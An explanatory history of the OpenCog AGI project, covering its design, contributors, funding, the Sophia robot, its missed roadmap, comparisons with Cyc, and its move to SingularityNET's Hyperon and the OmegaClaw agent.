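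A program called RelEx reads this result and produces relations showing that "cat" is the subject of "chase", that "mouse" is its object, and that the event is in the past. More rules convert these relations into atoms.

People wrote the dictionary and most of the rules by hand. In the 2012 overview, Goertzel treated them as a starting point and expected CogPrime to revise them from experience. Until it could, someone had to add a rule for each construction the existing ones missed.

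### Cognitive synergy

Many AI systems already contained a reasoner, a learning algorithm and a parser. Goertzel believed the "main missing ingredient in AI so far" was cognitive synergy, in which different algorithms help each other past the points where each would get stuck alone. He compared such a system to the organs of a body, which evolution has fitted closely together.

The 2017 paper gives the example of a system that has stored the fact that Bob is nice and must determine whether he is helpful. PLN might search a huge number of statements without finding a chain that connects the two traits. MOSES could instead use records of many people to evolve a small program that predicts who is helpful. If that program depends heavily on niceness, the system can turn it into a statement with a probability, which PLN can then use in its reasoning.

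Goertzel expresses this as an inequality. Two algorithms have synergy if converting a problem from one's terms into the other's, solving it there and converting the answer back often takes much less computation than solving it directly. If PLN alone would take a million steps to solve a problem, while MOSES would take 50,000 and each conversion 1,000, then using MOSES reduces the total to 52,000 steps. If each conversion took a million steps, using PLN alone would be faster.

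Other parts of CogPrime would cooperate in similar ways. When PLN or MOSES ran out of useful combinations of existing concepts, a clustering algorithm could group similar atoms into a new concept, or a blending algorithm could merge two old ones. Attention allocation would help all these algorithms choose atoms, and would use the links they created to decide where to spread importance next.

When OpenCog was nine years old, its central hypothesis of synergy between separately designed algorithms was plausible but still had little evidence. Goertzel described his own arguments about CogPrime as "hand-wavy" and said that nobody had yet systematically tested whether clustering and blending help each other.

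It was also the riskiest part of the design, because the benefits might not appear until most of the components worked together. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) imagine an AGI that needs ten components. With eight of them it would be badly impaired, and with six or seven it might "hardly do anything at all". They also suggest that a simpler program built for one task would beat the unfinished AGI on any test its developers might choose. They conclude that developers "shouldn't worry all that much about producing compelling intermediary results".

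This could be true, but it removes the usual way of finding out that a design is wrong, because a good design would look as unimpressive as a bad one until it was nearly complete. Ten components also form 45 pairs, and a weak connection in any pair might explain a disappointing result. Goertzel and Wigmore saw the difficulty and said they would love to have a rigorous test to show to sceptics and funders. Three years later, in the survey *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2014) still described measures of partial progress as controversial. People who train a language model can measure partial progress more easily, because they can watch its prediction errors fall during training and compare them with those of a smaller model.

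One reader of the 2011 post suggested using a large set of varied tests, but Goertzel replied that the winner would depend on how the tests were weighted. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore had a more serious worry, that a small improvement in behaviour might require a huge and perhaps unfindable change in the design. He wanted to stay close to human psychology because evolution had already found a working design there. Goertzel agreed that most of OpenCog's modules were sensitive to small changes even internally, but thought that careful analysis could still find designs that work.

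### Parts that strangers could write

OpenCog's software was designed to let people easily contribute individual parts. OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project* describes a common platform with services like those of an operating system and stable interfaces, the fixed sets of commands through which one program uses another. A contributor could write a new algorithm as a plug-in called a MindAgent, and a scheduler would give it regular turns to run. The MindAgent would exchange information with other algorithms through the AtomSpace, so in principle the contributor would not need to read their code. OpenCog keeps the AtomSpace, MOSES and Link Grammar in separate public repositories, so people can also work on one without downloading the others.

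Linux accepts drivers for new printers or network cards in much the same way. A driver's author needs to know the device and the kernel's interface, but not the other drivers. The author can tell whether the device works, and benefits right away if it does.

Cognitive synergy makes this division of labour much harder. Goertzel wanted each algorithm to take account of the details of how the others represent their knowledge, and to respond quickly enough not to hold them up. An outside contributor who wanted to improve MOSES for CogPrime would therefore have to learn a good deal about PLN as well. A stable interface can guarantee that two programs exchange data correctly, but not that the data will be useful to the receiving program. If the new version of MOSES marked far more atoms as important, it could draw attention away from the atoms that PLN needed, even if MOSES itself worked better.

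Goertzel and Wigmore reported that preparing an algorithm for tight integration with the rest of OpenCog usually took more work than preparing a similar one to run alone. This gave volunteers a reason to work on parts that were useful by themselves, such as Link Grammar, which a word processor can use to check grammar. Such work adds to the code that OpenCog can use but does little to test whether the parts produce synergy. Testing this requires people who understand several parts at once, and a large group of occasional contributors may include very few of them.

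### Why graphics chips helped so little

Neural networks became much faster when researchers moved them to graphics chips, which companies had developed for video games. These chips contain thousands of small arithmetic units and work best when many units carry out the same instruction on numbers stored next to each other in memory.

Multiplying matrices, the main work of a neural network, suits these chips almost perfectly. To multiply two 5,000 by 5,000 matrices, a chip performs 250 billion operations on only 50 million numbers, using each number in 5,000 multiplications. The chip can fetch a block of numbers once and keep its units busy for a long time.

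Searching the AtomSpace, by contrast, involves almost no arithmetic. A program that starts at "pond" has to read that atom's links to find where "duck" is in memory, then read the links of "duck" to find the next atom. At each step it does little more than compare a name or a type. Fetching data from an unpredictable place in main memory takes roughly a ten-millionth of a second. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second could do 40 million operations in that time, but the search would leave almost all of that capacity unused.

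The slow part of PLN is finding the premises for each inference. The deduction formula takes only eight operations, and a graphics chip could apply it to millions of cases at once if another program had already found the premises and lined them up in memory. A chip can also run many searches side by side, working on some while others wait, and this speeds up some algorithms on simple graphs. The AtomSpace is harder to handle because it has many types of atom and links that vary in length and can lead to other links, and several algorithms may be changing it during the search. Searches that take different paths also need different instructions, so units that share an instruction have to wait for one another.

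OpenCog's developers encountered the mismatch when Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov connected the system to Torch, a software library for neural networks. Goertzel and colleagues report that the combination was inefficient because OpenCog was considerably slower than neural-network software, especially when that software ran on graphics chips. This was one reason for the decision to rewrite OpenCog.

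## What did OpenCog achieve from 2008 to 2020?

In OpenCog's first twelve years, its developers built a working AtomSpace, a reasoning engine, a virtual dog that answered questions about its surroundings, and software that sometimes controlled a famous robot. They did not produce a general intelligence, or even the childlike one that Goertzel hoped to teach. The project's 2011 roadmap had given 2019–2021 as the date for human-level AGI.

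### From private code to public code

OpenCog grew out of two companies, Webmind and Novamente. Goertzel co-founded Webmind in New York in the late 1990s, and it collapsed in 2001. He and several colleagues then started Novamente, which took on commercial contracts alongside its research. The first OpenCog code went online on 21 January 2008.

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, paid the first salaries. According to OpenCog's wiki, it funded the engineer Gustavo Gama full time and the developer Joel Pitt part time from January 2008. The Institute and Novamente were the founding sponsors. Goertzel was the Institute's research director and Novamente's chief executive, so although OpenCog's code was public, its backers were few and closely connected.

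Novamente's code needed work before outsiders could use it. A 2008 project blog post, reproduced on Open Hub, describes three developers removing "crufty and embarrassing bits" while Goertzel converted the company's documentation. According to the wiki, a release of the OpenCog framework was expected in the second half of that year. In October 2025, the project summary on Open Hub still listed no official release. People could download the code throughout, but only in whatever state the developers had left it.

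The Singularity Institute was still sponsoring OpenCog's student programmers in 2009 (Google Summer of Code, *OpenCog sponsored by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence*, 2009), but it had stopped supporting the project by late 2010. In October 2010, Goertzel published a blog post disputing the Institute's view that anyone who built an advanced AGI without proof of its safety would probably cause human extinction.

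### Who wrote the code

OpenCog's first large group of newcomers came through Google's Summer of Code, which pays students to work on open-source software for three months. In 2008 the programme funded eleven students to work on OpenCog and a sister project, OpenBiomind, which analyses biological data. Goertzel described the results in *OpenCog and GSoC* (Google Open Source Blog, 2008).

Goertzel thought the greatest success was a new algorithm for the Link Grammar parser by a student, Filip Maric. The algorithm turned parsing a sentence into a long list of true-or-false conditions and used a standard solver to satisfy them all at once. The new parser found the best readings of a sentence faster than the old one, though it needed a couple more months of work. Another student moved much of PLN from Novamente's private code to OpenCog. The other two projects Goertzel singled out were both for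 OpenBiomind. One was a graphical interface, and the other was a new method for picking out the most informative features of a dataset.

Goertzel wrote that the best projects had split off "summer sized chunks" that were useful on their own. None of the four projects he singled out tested cognitive synergy.

Google's programme brought in fewer new people in 2009, when three of the nine students chosen had already made significant contributions to the code, according to Goertzel's announcement. Each student received $4,500. OpenCog took part again in 2014, when Google Summer of Code's *The OpenCog Foundation* (2014) told applicants that the project had a detailed plan and the ability to carry it out. It also said OpenCog was "not centrally concerned" with more accurate classification or more efficient computer vision, two areas where neural networks were improving quickly.

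Ecosyste.ms' *opencog / opencog* counts 164 authors in the project's main code collection, who made 25,327 commits, or saved sets of changes. One person made about 46% of the commits, and the other 163 people averaged about 85 each. Open Hub's *Project Summary* lists a similar number, 173 developers, over the project's history. Linux had more than twelve times as many developers in the ten-week cycle that Corbet analysed.

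The AtomSpace also depended heavily on one programmer. Open Hub lists more than 20,000 C++ commits by Vepstas across several projects over nearly nineteen years, almost 13,000 of them to the AtomSpace. Commits are a crude measure of contribution, since some people save their work more often than others and most of the thinking behind a design isn't counted. But because one person made nearly half the changes, the AtomSpace didn't have the pool of talent that Raymond and Goertzel were counting on.

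Part of the trouble was getting the software to run. In a 2011 online discussion, a programmer complained that a copy of OpenCog downloaded in November 2009 would not compile. The programmer found that much of the code looked empty, and read in its comments that Novamente had not yet released some pieces. The programmer accused Goertzel of holding back the important parts until somebody paid for them.

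Pitt and another developer, Nil Geisweiller, rejected this, replying that the team had released all the major features during 2008 and 2009 and that the core of OpenCog had never needed private code to compile. Novamente had written some of the remaining features in a hurry for clients, so rewriting them was easier than cleaning them up. The programmer accepted that the complaint might be out of date.

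Both sides may have been right, since a newcomer who arrived while the team was still moving code across could have found large gaps in a system that worked for its developers. Pitt also acknowledged that the team received many emails from people who could not compile OpenCog, but said the team usually helped them. Running the virtual pet required two computers, or one emulating a second, because OpenCog ran on Linux and the game world ran on Windows. Geisweiller admitted that the tools for programming a game character were very hard to understand.

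The programmer had never asked for help, expecting condescending replies, and had assumed that outsiders had to join an inner circle before contributing. OpenCog's licence let anyone change the code, but the programmer gave up before changing any.

### Who paid

The largest grants with known amounts came from the Hong Kong government. A document in the Epstein Files, which the US Department of Justice released, describes a project to use OpenCog to build a simple AGI prototype in a video-game world. The Hong Kong government paid 90% of the cost. Novamente had to find the other 10%, about $40,000, so the total budget was roughly $400,000.

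The first $20,000 of Novamente's share came from the foundation of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. The foundation gave the money to Humanity+, a transhumanist non-profit, which passed it to Novamente. At a ratio of nine to one, this donation was enough to match $180,000 of public money.

Mycroft reports in *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million in Hong Kong* that Epstein committed at least $113,000 to Goertzel over the years, and that this funding helped secure at least HK$8.9 million (about $1.14 million) in Hong Kong government grants.

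Goertzel had hoped for much more from Epstein. Epstein Exposed's *EFTA02677598* lists a March 2010 draft proposal for a $3 million "robotic AGI toddler", written by Goertzel and Itamar Arel, the researcher behind OpenCog's vision system, DeSTIN. Epstein's known commitments were less than 4% of that sum. In *Goertzel vs Epstein*, Goertzel calls the funding modest and denies any involvement in Epstein's personal life. Yenişafak's *Epstein funded Hong Kong AI research through disgraced financier's grants* (2026) reports that Goertzel regrets the connection but quotes him as saying that "getting research money is hard."

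| Funder or supporter | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Singularity Institute | Pay for one full-time and one part-time developer from 2008; sponsorship ended by late 2010 |
| Novamente | The original code, staff time and its share of the Hong Kong project |
| Google | Payments to students, including eleven in 2008 and nine in 2009 |
| Hong Kong government | At least HK$8.9 million in grants |
| Hong Kong Polytechnic University | Partner in the government-funded research |
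| Jeffrey Epstein and the Jeffrey Epstein VI Foundation | At least $113,000 in commitments, some of it through other organisations |
| Hanson Robotics | Work for OpenCog developers on its robots, from 2013 |
| SingularityNET, an AI marketplace that Goertzel co-founded in 2017 | Developers on its own staff |

The Hong Kong grants and Epstein's commitments add up to about $1.25 million over several years. This total leaves out salaries that companies paid, so OpenCog's real budget was larger, but it was still small compared with what Goertzel wanted. He estimated that a team of 33 people with $5 million a year, about $150,000 per person, could build an AGI toddler. The $1.25 million would have funded that team for three months.

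Much of the money also paid for other work. In the 2011 discussion, Geisweiller said that only the Hong Kong team and some students in China could concentrate on OpenCog. Everyone else contributed through loosely related contracts, which did not always advance the project.

### From a virtual dog to Sophia

OpenCog's early experiments were small. In 2008, Pitt used PLN to infer indirect associations between words from associations that another program had found in text. The data were very simple, according to the project blog on Open Hub, and Pitt used PLN's basic formulas without its more detailed measure of confidence. His first program for chaining inferences could use only deduction. Jared Wigmore later wrote a general version that could apply PLN's other rules, according to another post on Open Hub.

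The virtual dog, which combined several components, could play fetch, and by about 2010 it could also answer questions about where things were. According to the blog on Open Hub, the developers then wrote rules that let it identify many more spatial relationships. This was useful progress, but the programmers supplied the new abilities rather than the dog learning them.

Later applications were more practical. OpenCog's GitHub page lists work on financial systems, genomics and predicting medical risk from clinicians' notes. These projects tested parts of the software on real problems and gave the developers work, though the page warns potential contributors that the commercial projects "don't pay the bills." But a company that wants to analyse genes has no reason to pay for software with a child's understanding of the world, so little of this work would have brought CogPrime closer to completion.

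OpenCog's best-known application was Sophia, a humanlike robot from Hanson Robotics in Hong Kong. Linas Vepstas began working for the company in 2014, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Linas Vepstas*. Goertzel was its chief scientist until early 2019, according to The Next Web's *All Articles By Ben Goertzel and Alexey Potapov*. Saudi Arabia granted Sophia citizenship in 2017, and many people assumed it had human-level intelligence.

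Sophia ran without OpenCog in most of its public appearances. Goertzel explained in 2018 that the company had three ways of controlling the robot. For speeches, and for some interviews with questions agreed in advance, staff used a program that played back a script. For freer conversation they often used a chatbot, which chose most of its replies from a large collection of templates. The third system, OpenCog, was still mostly a research project.

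Goertzel gave two examples from 2016 of robots that did use OpenCog. At a conference on AGI, Sophia held a conversation that relied largely on statistical models of Philip K. Dick's novels, which the developers had connected to OpenCog's dialogue system. Another Hanson robot, Han, used PLN to draw conclusions from pairs of simple statements. Goertzel called the logic "trivial" and said the demonstration was mainly an exercise in getting the systems to work together.

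OpenCog's role grew over the course of research on the robot Sophia as a meditation guide. The 2017 pilot used a simple chatbot script, which was enough for a narrow task. For the larger study later, the team switched to OpenCog because it could combine perception, movement and language more flexibly. Goertzel admitted that this was "not a highly sophisticated use of OpenCog". The team had worked for years before it had a version stable enough to control the robots in real time, in 2018, and that version still lacked most of OpenCog's learning and reasoning algorithms.

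Sophia was therefore good evidence that OpenCog could coordinate a robot's sensors, speech and movements, but very poor evidence of progress towards AGI. The audience usually saw a script or a chatbot, and even the OpenCog demonstrations used little of CogPrime. A notice in OpenCog's main code collection, much of which concerns chat and robot control, describes the contents as "very far from" AGI.

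### The 2011 roadmap

| Goal | Target date | What OpenCog's developers had by then |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in a game world with the abilities of a toddler | 2012 | A virtual pet and game-world prototypes, but no agent with a toddler's general abilities |
| An artificial scientist | 2018 | Tools for genomics, but no system that could do the work of a scientist |
| "Full-On Human Level AGI" | 2019–2021 | No AGI, and a decision to rewrite the software |

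Sceptics criticised the roadmap in the same online discussion in 2011. One argued that OpenCog could succeed only if an AGI program was simple enough to write with existing software tools and the team had the right idea of how to write it. The sceptic thought each condition unlikely and the two together very unlikely. Pitt answered that nobody would get better tools if everyone waited for someone else to build them.

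Another developer on the Hong Kong team conceded that the papers on OpenCog did not prove the design would work, but thought their mixture of intuition, mathematics and experimental results was good evidence that it would. The developer also thought that OpenCog needed no major conceptual breakthroughs and that, with adequate funding, it was unlikely to take more than about 20 years.

Pitt was less confident about the published dates and, when asked, put the chance of human-level AGI by 2021 at about 12%. The roadmap gave the date without a probability. If Pitt's estimate was reasonable, the failure to build AGI by 2021 is only weak evidence against the design, because one of the project's own developers had thought it would probably miss that date.

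OpenCog's goal of building an artificial toddler is a better test of its progress. The toddler was due within about a year and needed far less than human-level intelligence, and the Hong Kong team had a grant to build something like it. OpenCog's developers missed that goal too, and six years later they were still working on stable control of a robot.

Goertzel could reply that most of the design did not yet exist, since he had estimated that programmers had implemented only about 40% of CogPrime. His and Wigmore's argument about partial systems implies that a 40% version should look unimpressive even if the design is right. But the 2012 goal then seems odd, because the team must have expected a very incomplete CogPrime to behave like a toddler.

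### Money, machines and design

In 2020 Goertzel blamed lack of money for OpenCog's slow progress. This is plausible, because the project had only a few paid developers at a time, and many of them spent part of their week on robots or clients' data. The project also needed people to connect its components, which is slow, dull work that volunteers tend to avoid.

Vepstas gave a related explanation in a January 2019 blog post, *The Status of AGI and OpenCog*. He compared AGI research to astronomy, where anyone can look at the sky through binoculars, but important discoveries take an instrument like the Hubble Space Telescope. In this comparison, a shortage of expensive equipment matters more than a shortage of volunteers, the reverse of Raymond's view of ordinary software.

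The programmer Matt Mahoney, who had asked Vepstas about OpenCog's future, was harsher in a message to a mailing list on AGI. *The future of AGI* (2019) contains both this message and Goertzel's reply. Mahoney went through the components one by one:

- DeSTIN and MOSES never ran on hardware powerful enough for anything beyond toy problems.
- RelEx, the language system, broke down on unfamiliar sentences, struggled with ambiguity and had no effective way to learn from ordinary text.
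- The AtomSpace worked poorly when spread over many computers, and the developers never succeeded in using it to tie the other parts together.
- OpenCog had no large store of knowledge to reason about.

Mahoney concluded that investors and developers lost interest while companies such as Google and Apple used AI to recognise speech and faces and translate languages.

The complaint about hardware supports the explanation that OpenCog lacked money. Mahoney estimated that a brain performs about 10²⁵ operations in a lifetime. At the chip speed and rental price used earlier for a language model, running that many operations would cost about $14 million, far more than OpenCog's known grants. The comparison is rough because chips were slower in 2019 and an operation in a brain may not be equivalent to one on a chip.

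But OpenCog's shortage of computing power was partly a result of its design. It was poorly suited to graphics chips, so $14 million of computing would have done much more for a neural network than for PLN.

Mahoney's point about learning is also a criticism of OpenCog's design. Vepstas and other developers tried to solve the problem by inferring a grammar from raw text, and Goertzel wrote in 2018 that the team would soon use the results in Sophia. Years later, another member of the mailing list argued that this was the wrong thing to learn. Language models succeeded by predicting words without first inferring an explicit grammar, and the critic believed that neither people nor machines can write down a complete formal grammar of a human language.

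Goertzel agreed with Mahoney that funding and progress had fallen short, but maintained that "the basic architecture and underlying ideas remain sound". He pointed out that neural networks had also disappointed their inventors in the 1960s and early 1970s, and that their success had still seemed far off when he taught them in the 1990s. He also accused Mahoney of exaggerating the importance of hardware and underrating better algorithms.

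Neural networks looked like a failure for decades before they succeeded, but that doesn't mean OpenCog is also a good idea, because many designs are neglected for good reason. Neural networks also kept producing measurable results on small problems, such as reading handwritten digits, and the results improved as the networks grew. OpenCog had no comparable record of its components working steadily better together.

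Vepstas (2019) replied to Mahoney's message by calling it a "very nice post" and said he thought the two of them were on the same wavelength. *The future of AGI* (Benjamin, 2019) quotes a message he wrote three days later, in which he was "quite certain that one can do better than neural nets and more easily" and frustrated that he could not get anyone to understand how. Vepstas had more experience with OpenCog's code than almost anyone, and anybody can try an idea in an open project, but that does not guarantee that others will see the point of it.

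In the same exchange, Peter Voss, whose company ran a closed project of a similar size, wrote that the company had spent about $10 million and 150 person-years on AGI over 17 years. It had turned an early version into a commercial product, and a related business employed about 100 people. Voss had not built an AGI either, and thought that $100 million could bring a working prototype much closer. But he doubted that money was enough. He thought DeepMind had already spent $200 or $300 million without using it well, because it lacked "a proper theory of intelligence".

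Voss's small team had private code, paying customers and steady leadership, and it did not reach AGI either. This suggests that openness was not what kept OpenCog from reaching it. Secrecy may have helped Voss sell a product, but the two projects differed in many other ways, including Voss's decision to limit his to language and conversation.

### The $200 million comparison

If a lack of money explains OpenCog's results, a similar project with a much larger budget should have done much better. The closest test is Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984 at a research consortium. His team set out to give a computer common sense by writing down, in a form of logic it could use, things everyone knows, such as that parents are older than their children. MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* reports that the project became a separate company in 1994 and won its first substantial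 government contract in 1996.

Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that his team had spent a person-century on the system and entered about a million common-sense statements by hand. He believed that once Cyc had enough knowledge, it would begin to learn by reading and eventually carry out its own scientific experiments. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes the writer Yuxi Liu, who says that Cyc grew to about 30 million statements after $200 million in spending and 2,000 person-years of work, but that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came.

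Over forty years, this averages $5 million and 50 people a year. Goertzel had asked for $5 million and 33 people. Lenat therefore had roughly the budget Goertzel wanted, for far longer than Goertzel expected to need it, and did not produce an AGI.

Cyc's failure does not prove that a well-funded OpenCog would also have failed, because their designs differed. Lenat's staff typed in most of Cyc's knowledge, while CogPrime was supposed to acquire its own through experience. Goertzel could fairly argue that Cyc spent $200 million on the wrong approach, so its failure is weak evidence about what the right one would achieve with $5 million a year.

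OpenCog and Lenat's Cyc were more alike in practice than their designs suggest. People wrote most of OpenCog's grammar rules and the virtual pet's rules about space, and the system never became able to replace them with better rules of its own. Both projects depended on their systems eventually having enough knowledge to keep learning on their own. Lenat's team had enough money to work toward that point for decades.

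Cyc also makes it harder to blame OpenCog's results on its open development. Lenat's company kept most of Cyc private and became financially stable by selling services. Outside researchers found Cyc hard to use, and its free version, OpenCyc, eventually shut down. The company could pay people to work on a difficult idea for much longer than OpenCog could, but it still could not make the idea work.

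### The parts that OpenCog abandoned

OpenCog's own GitHub page now lists PLN, the attention system, MOSES, RelEx and the Sophia software as "fossils". It describes them as educational and fun experiments that "turned out to be unworkable", though they supported some of the design ideas and contain salvageable parts. None of the methods that CogPrime was to combine for reasoning, learning and attention remains in active use in the project in its original form.

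Lack of money alone does not easily explain this. Developers who run out of funds would normally call their components unfinished, while "unworkable" is a judgement on the components themselves. Software can be unworkable because the theory behind it is wrong, because it runs too slowly, or because its code is so tangled that nobody wants to repair it. The page does not distinguish between these problems, and a better-funded team might have fixed the last two.

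Only some of the people who built OpenCog share this verdict. The page directs contributors to Vepstas, who continued to develop the AtomSpace and regards it as the core of the system. The same page describes a new version of MOSES for the AtomSpace as promising but incomplete. Goertzel blamed the old software more than the ideas, and kept PLN, attention allocation and program evolution in the rewrite.

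## What became of OpenCog after it moved to SingularityNET?

Goertzel blamed OpenCog's slow progress on a lack of money. In 2017 he co-founded SingularityNET, which raised $36 million that year by selling a crypto token to the public. This was about 29 times as much as the Hong Kong grants and Epstein's commitments combined.

### The token sale

SingularityNET's crypto token, called AGI, was a unit of value on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Holders would use it to buy and sell AI services and to help govern the platform, according to Vator's *SingularityNET is launching an ICO to help fund their blockchain-based AI platform* (2017). Sophia, the Hanson robot with the title "Chief Humanoid", announced the token sale at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon.

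The tokens sold out in 66 seconds, according to finews.asia. SingularityNET's press release, which FinSMEs (2017) reprinted, put total demand at $361 million, about ten times what the organisation accepted. Much of this enthusiasm was probably for tokens in general. New tokens raised roughly $3.5 billion in 2017, according to finews.asia, and Filecoin alone raised $257 million. The speed of the sale is therefore poor evidence that the 20,000 would-be investors had studied and liked OpenCog's design.

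In *SingularityNET's Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*, on his website, Goertzel wrote that he had "finally gotten some significant funding behind my AGI visions". The funding would have lasted seven years at the $5 million a year he had wanted for a team of 33, but SingularityNET also had to build a marketplace.

In that marketplace, a developer would publish an AI program, such as one that transcribes speech, and set a price in tokens. A customer would send a recording, pay, and get back the text. The customer could also be another AI program. For example, a robot looking at a French road sign could pay one program to read it and a second to translate it. A large enough network of specialized programs might handle tasks that none of them could do alone.

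Goertzel had wanted a decentralised AI network since the 1990s. He and his colleagues recount in their 2023 overview of OpenCog's successor that Webmind, his first AI company, tried to run pattern-recognising programs across the internet as the core of a "global brain". He also thought that decentralised control would keep early AGIs away from organisations with narrow goals. He briefly considered digital money as a first use for such a network, but expected it to be too slow to compete with Visa.

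Payment might have solved one of OpenCog's problems by giving people a reason to maintain components after they lost interest in them. But cognitive synergy depends on components sharing unfinished work, and a marketplace sells finished answers. A robot that buys a translation, for example, gets no information about how the translator produced it. Even a busy marketplace would therefore have tested a much looser idea than CogPrime.

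### An alliance of tokens

In March 2024, SingularityNET formed the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance with two other crypto projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol. They planned to merge their tokens into Fetch.ai's token, FET. From July, holders of SingularityNET's token, by then renamed AGIX, could exchange 1,000 AGIX for about 433 FET. CUDOS, a project that supplies computing power, joined after a vote in September. The partners meant to rename the merged token ASI, but Datawallet's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI)* (2026) reports that they never finished doing so.

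Exchanging one token for another brings in no new money. A project with a reserve of tokens pays its staff by selling some of them, so its budget rises and falls with the token's price. A merger can help if more people trade the combined token, because the project can then sell tokens without lowering the price as much.

The partners merged little else. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted that each would keep its own leadership, team and treasury, and that none had a fixed obligation to work with the others. This made the alliance closer to a shared currency than to a research lab with the combined staff of three projects. The partners proposed Goertzel as its chief executive and Humayun Sheikh, the founder of Fetch.ai, as chairman of its council.

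Ocean left the alliance in October 2025. According to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*, it wanted its own funding and token, though holders had already converted about 81% of the supply to FET. The remaining partners then argued with Ocean about 661 million OCEAN tokens. Somebody had exchanged them for FET that July, and they eventually raised about $22.4 million. Ocean says the tokens belonged to a separate body that it does not control. ASI Alliance's *To the ASI & Ocean Communities* cites a 2023 document in which Ocean described 51% of its supply as "for community incentives".

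Whoever is right, Hyperon's developers had no part in the dispute but could still have been harmed by it. When one partner sells a large holding of a shared token, the price may fall, which reduces the value of the other partners' reserves.

### Rewriting the AtomSpace

SingularityNET began rewriting OpenCog in 2020 under the name Hyperon. Goertzel and colleagues kept the theory of mind behind the old system but redesigned the software for "greater scalability, usability and mathematical elegance". The first two aims addressed familiar complaints that OpenCog was slow and hard to get running.

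Hyperon can store its graph on many machines, in what its developers call the distributed AtomSpace, so the graph can outgrow the memory of any one computer. When a program sends a query, the system looks for matching atoms on whichever machines hold them. Following a link from one machine to another is slow, though. If "pond" is on one machine and "duck" on another, the program has to wait for a message to cross the network, which usually takes hundreds of times as long as a read from main memory, even inside one data centre. Developers can reduce these delays by keeping closely related atoms together or sending the whole query to the data, but in a densely linked graph some useful links will always run between machines.

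The other major change is a new programming language, MeTTa. This short program stores two facts and a rule, then asks a question:

```
(is-a Daisy duck)
(lives-at duck pond)
(= (found-at $place)
   (match &self (, (lives-at $kind $place) (is-a $who $kind)) $who))
!(found-at pond)
```

Words that begin with a dollar sign are blanks. The rule, which begins with the equals sign, finds individual animals at a place by searching the current AtomSpace, `&self`, for a kind of animal that lives there and an individual of that kind. The last line fills in "pond" for the place. The AtomSpace contains the facts that ducks live at the pond and that Daisy is a duck, so MeTTa returns `Daisy`. If the AtomSpace contained a second duck, MeTTa would return both.

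The rule is itself an atom, stored beside the facts. Another program can look up every rule that mentions `lives-at`, change one, and run the new version. The old AtomSpace could also hold programs as atoms, but MeTTa makes this the normal way to write them, because the team hopes that Hyperon will eventually improve its own code. This flexibility tends to make programs slower, because a MeTTa interpreter may have to search for a rule that fits, while a conventional compiled program already has its next instruction in place.

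ASI Alliance staff presented Hyperon Alpha 1 on 13 November 2025, at the same Lisbon conference where Sophia had announced the token sale eight years earlier. "Alpha" normally means an early version for testing. SecurityBrief Asia reports that the release included improved versions of the AtomSpace and MeTTa. The alliance released an early developer network for ASI:Chain at the same time, a blockchain meant to run large numbers of AI agents.

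In Info-Tech Research Group's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, an interview from late 2025, the results Goertzel described were small demonstrations. His own team had used a probabilistic logic engine to propose hypotheses from a biology database, and another group had used a different uncertain logic to steer a small robot. Five years earlier, he said, there had been almost no practical demonstrations at the annual AGI conference. But he thought really exciting results would require these alternative methods to work on a large scale, and nobody had achieved that yet.

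The same was true of the neural networks that his team wanted to add to Hyperon. Backpropagation, the usual way to correct a network's weights, works backwards from the final error through every layer. In predictive coding, each part of the network instead predicts the activity of its neighbours and adjusts its own weights when the prediction is wrong. Because the parts can learn separately, the system could in principle keep learning after its release instead of waiting for the next big training run. Goertzel complained that large companies ignored the method and said everyone would "jump on board" once his team had a large working example.

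### OmegaClaw

By 2026 the team had connected Hyperon to large language models, the kind of AI that had overtaken it, through OmegaClaw, an open-source agent. An agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and acts on its answers. The documentation, *OmegaClaw Core*, describes an agent that runs in a continuous loop and manages its own goals, whereas an ordinary chatbot waits for the next message. OmegaClaw keeps its long-term memory in an AtomSpace and can use PLN or a second reasoning system to draw conclusions from that memory.

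The second system is the AI researcher Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL). Its revision rule illustrates what a symbolic memory can add. NAL gives each belief a frequency *f*, the share of the evidence in its favour, and a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. In the usual version, a belief's evidence has the weight *w* = *c*/(1 − *c*), and the rule combines two beliefs by adding their weights and taking the weighted average of their frequencies.

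Suppose an agent believes with confidence 0.5 that a shop opens on Sundays, which gives the belief a weight of 1. The owner then says the shop is closed that day, and the agent gives this a confidence of 0.9, for a weight of 9. The combined frequency is (1 × 1 + 9 × 0)/10 = 0.1, and the confidence is 10/11, or about 0.91. The agent now believes the shop is probably closed, and it has a record of why its belief changed.

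The rule applies only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. If they are not, SingularityNET explains, the agent keeps the more confident belief, so reading the same rumour ten times should make it no surer than reading it once. This works only if the agent knows where its evidence came from. If ten websites copied one press release without saying so, the agent could still count them as ten sources.

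It is hard to tell how much of OmegaClaw's ability comes from Hyperon. In an August 2026 blog post, *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), Goertzel wrote that he and other users were moving control "step by step" out of the language model and into the AtomSpace, which suggests the language model still held a good deal of it. A fair test would compare the same model's performance on the same tasks with and without Hyperon's memory and reasoning.

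Goertzel plans to start with a group of OmegaClaw agents, add one mechanism, such as a new way to allocate attention, and have the agents write much of the code. The team would keep the mechanism if it improved performance under matched conditions. With three mechanisms, the team would test all eight combinations. Suppose the basic system scores 40, compared with 45 with memory alone, 43 with attention alone, and 60 with both. The separate gains add up to 8 points, so the other 12 points of the 20-point gain come from synergy.

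This would finally test OpenCog's central hypothesis, and it is a marked change from 2011, when Goertzel and Wigmore advised not worrying much about intermediate results. Goertzel still expects some sudden jumps when enough parts are in place. But he now also expects a good component to improve many measurements as soon as it is added, which critics can check.

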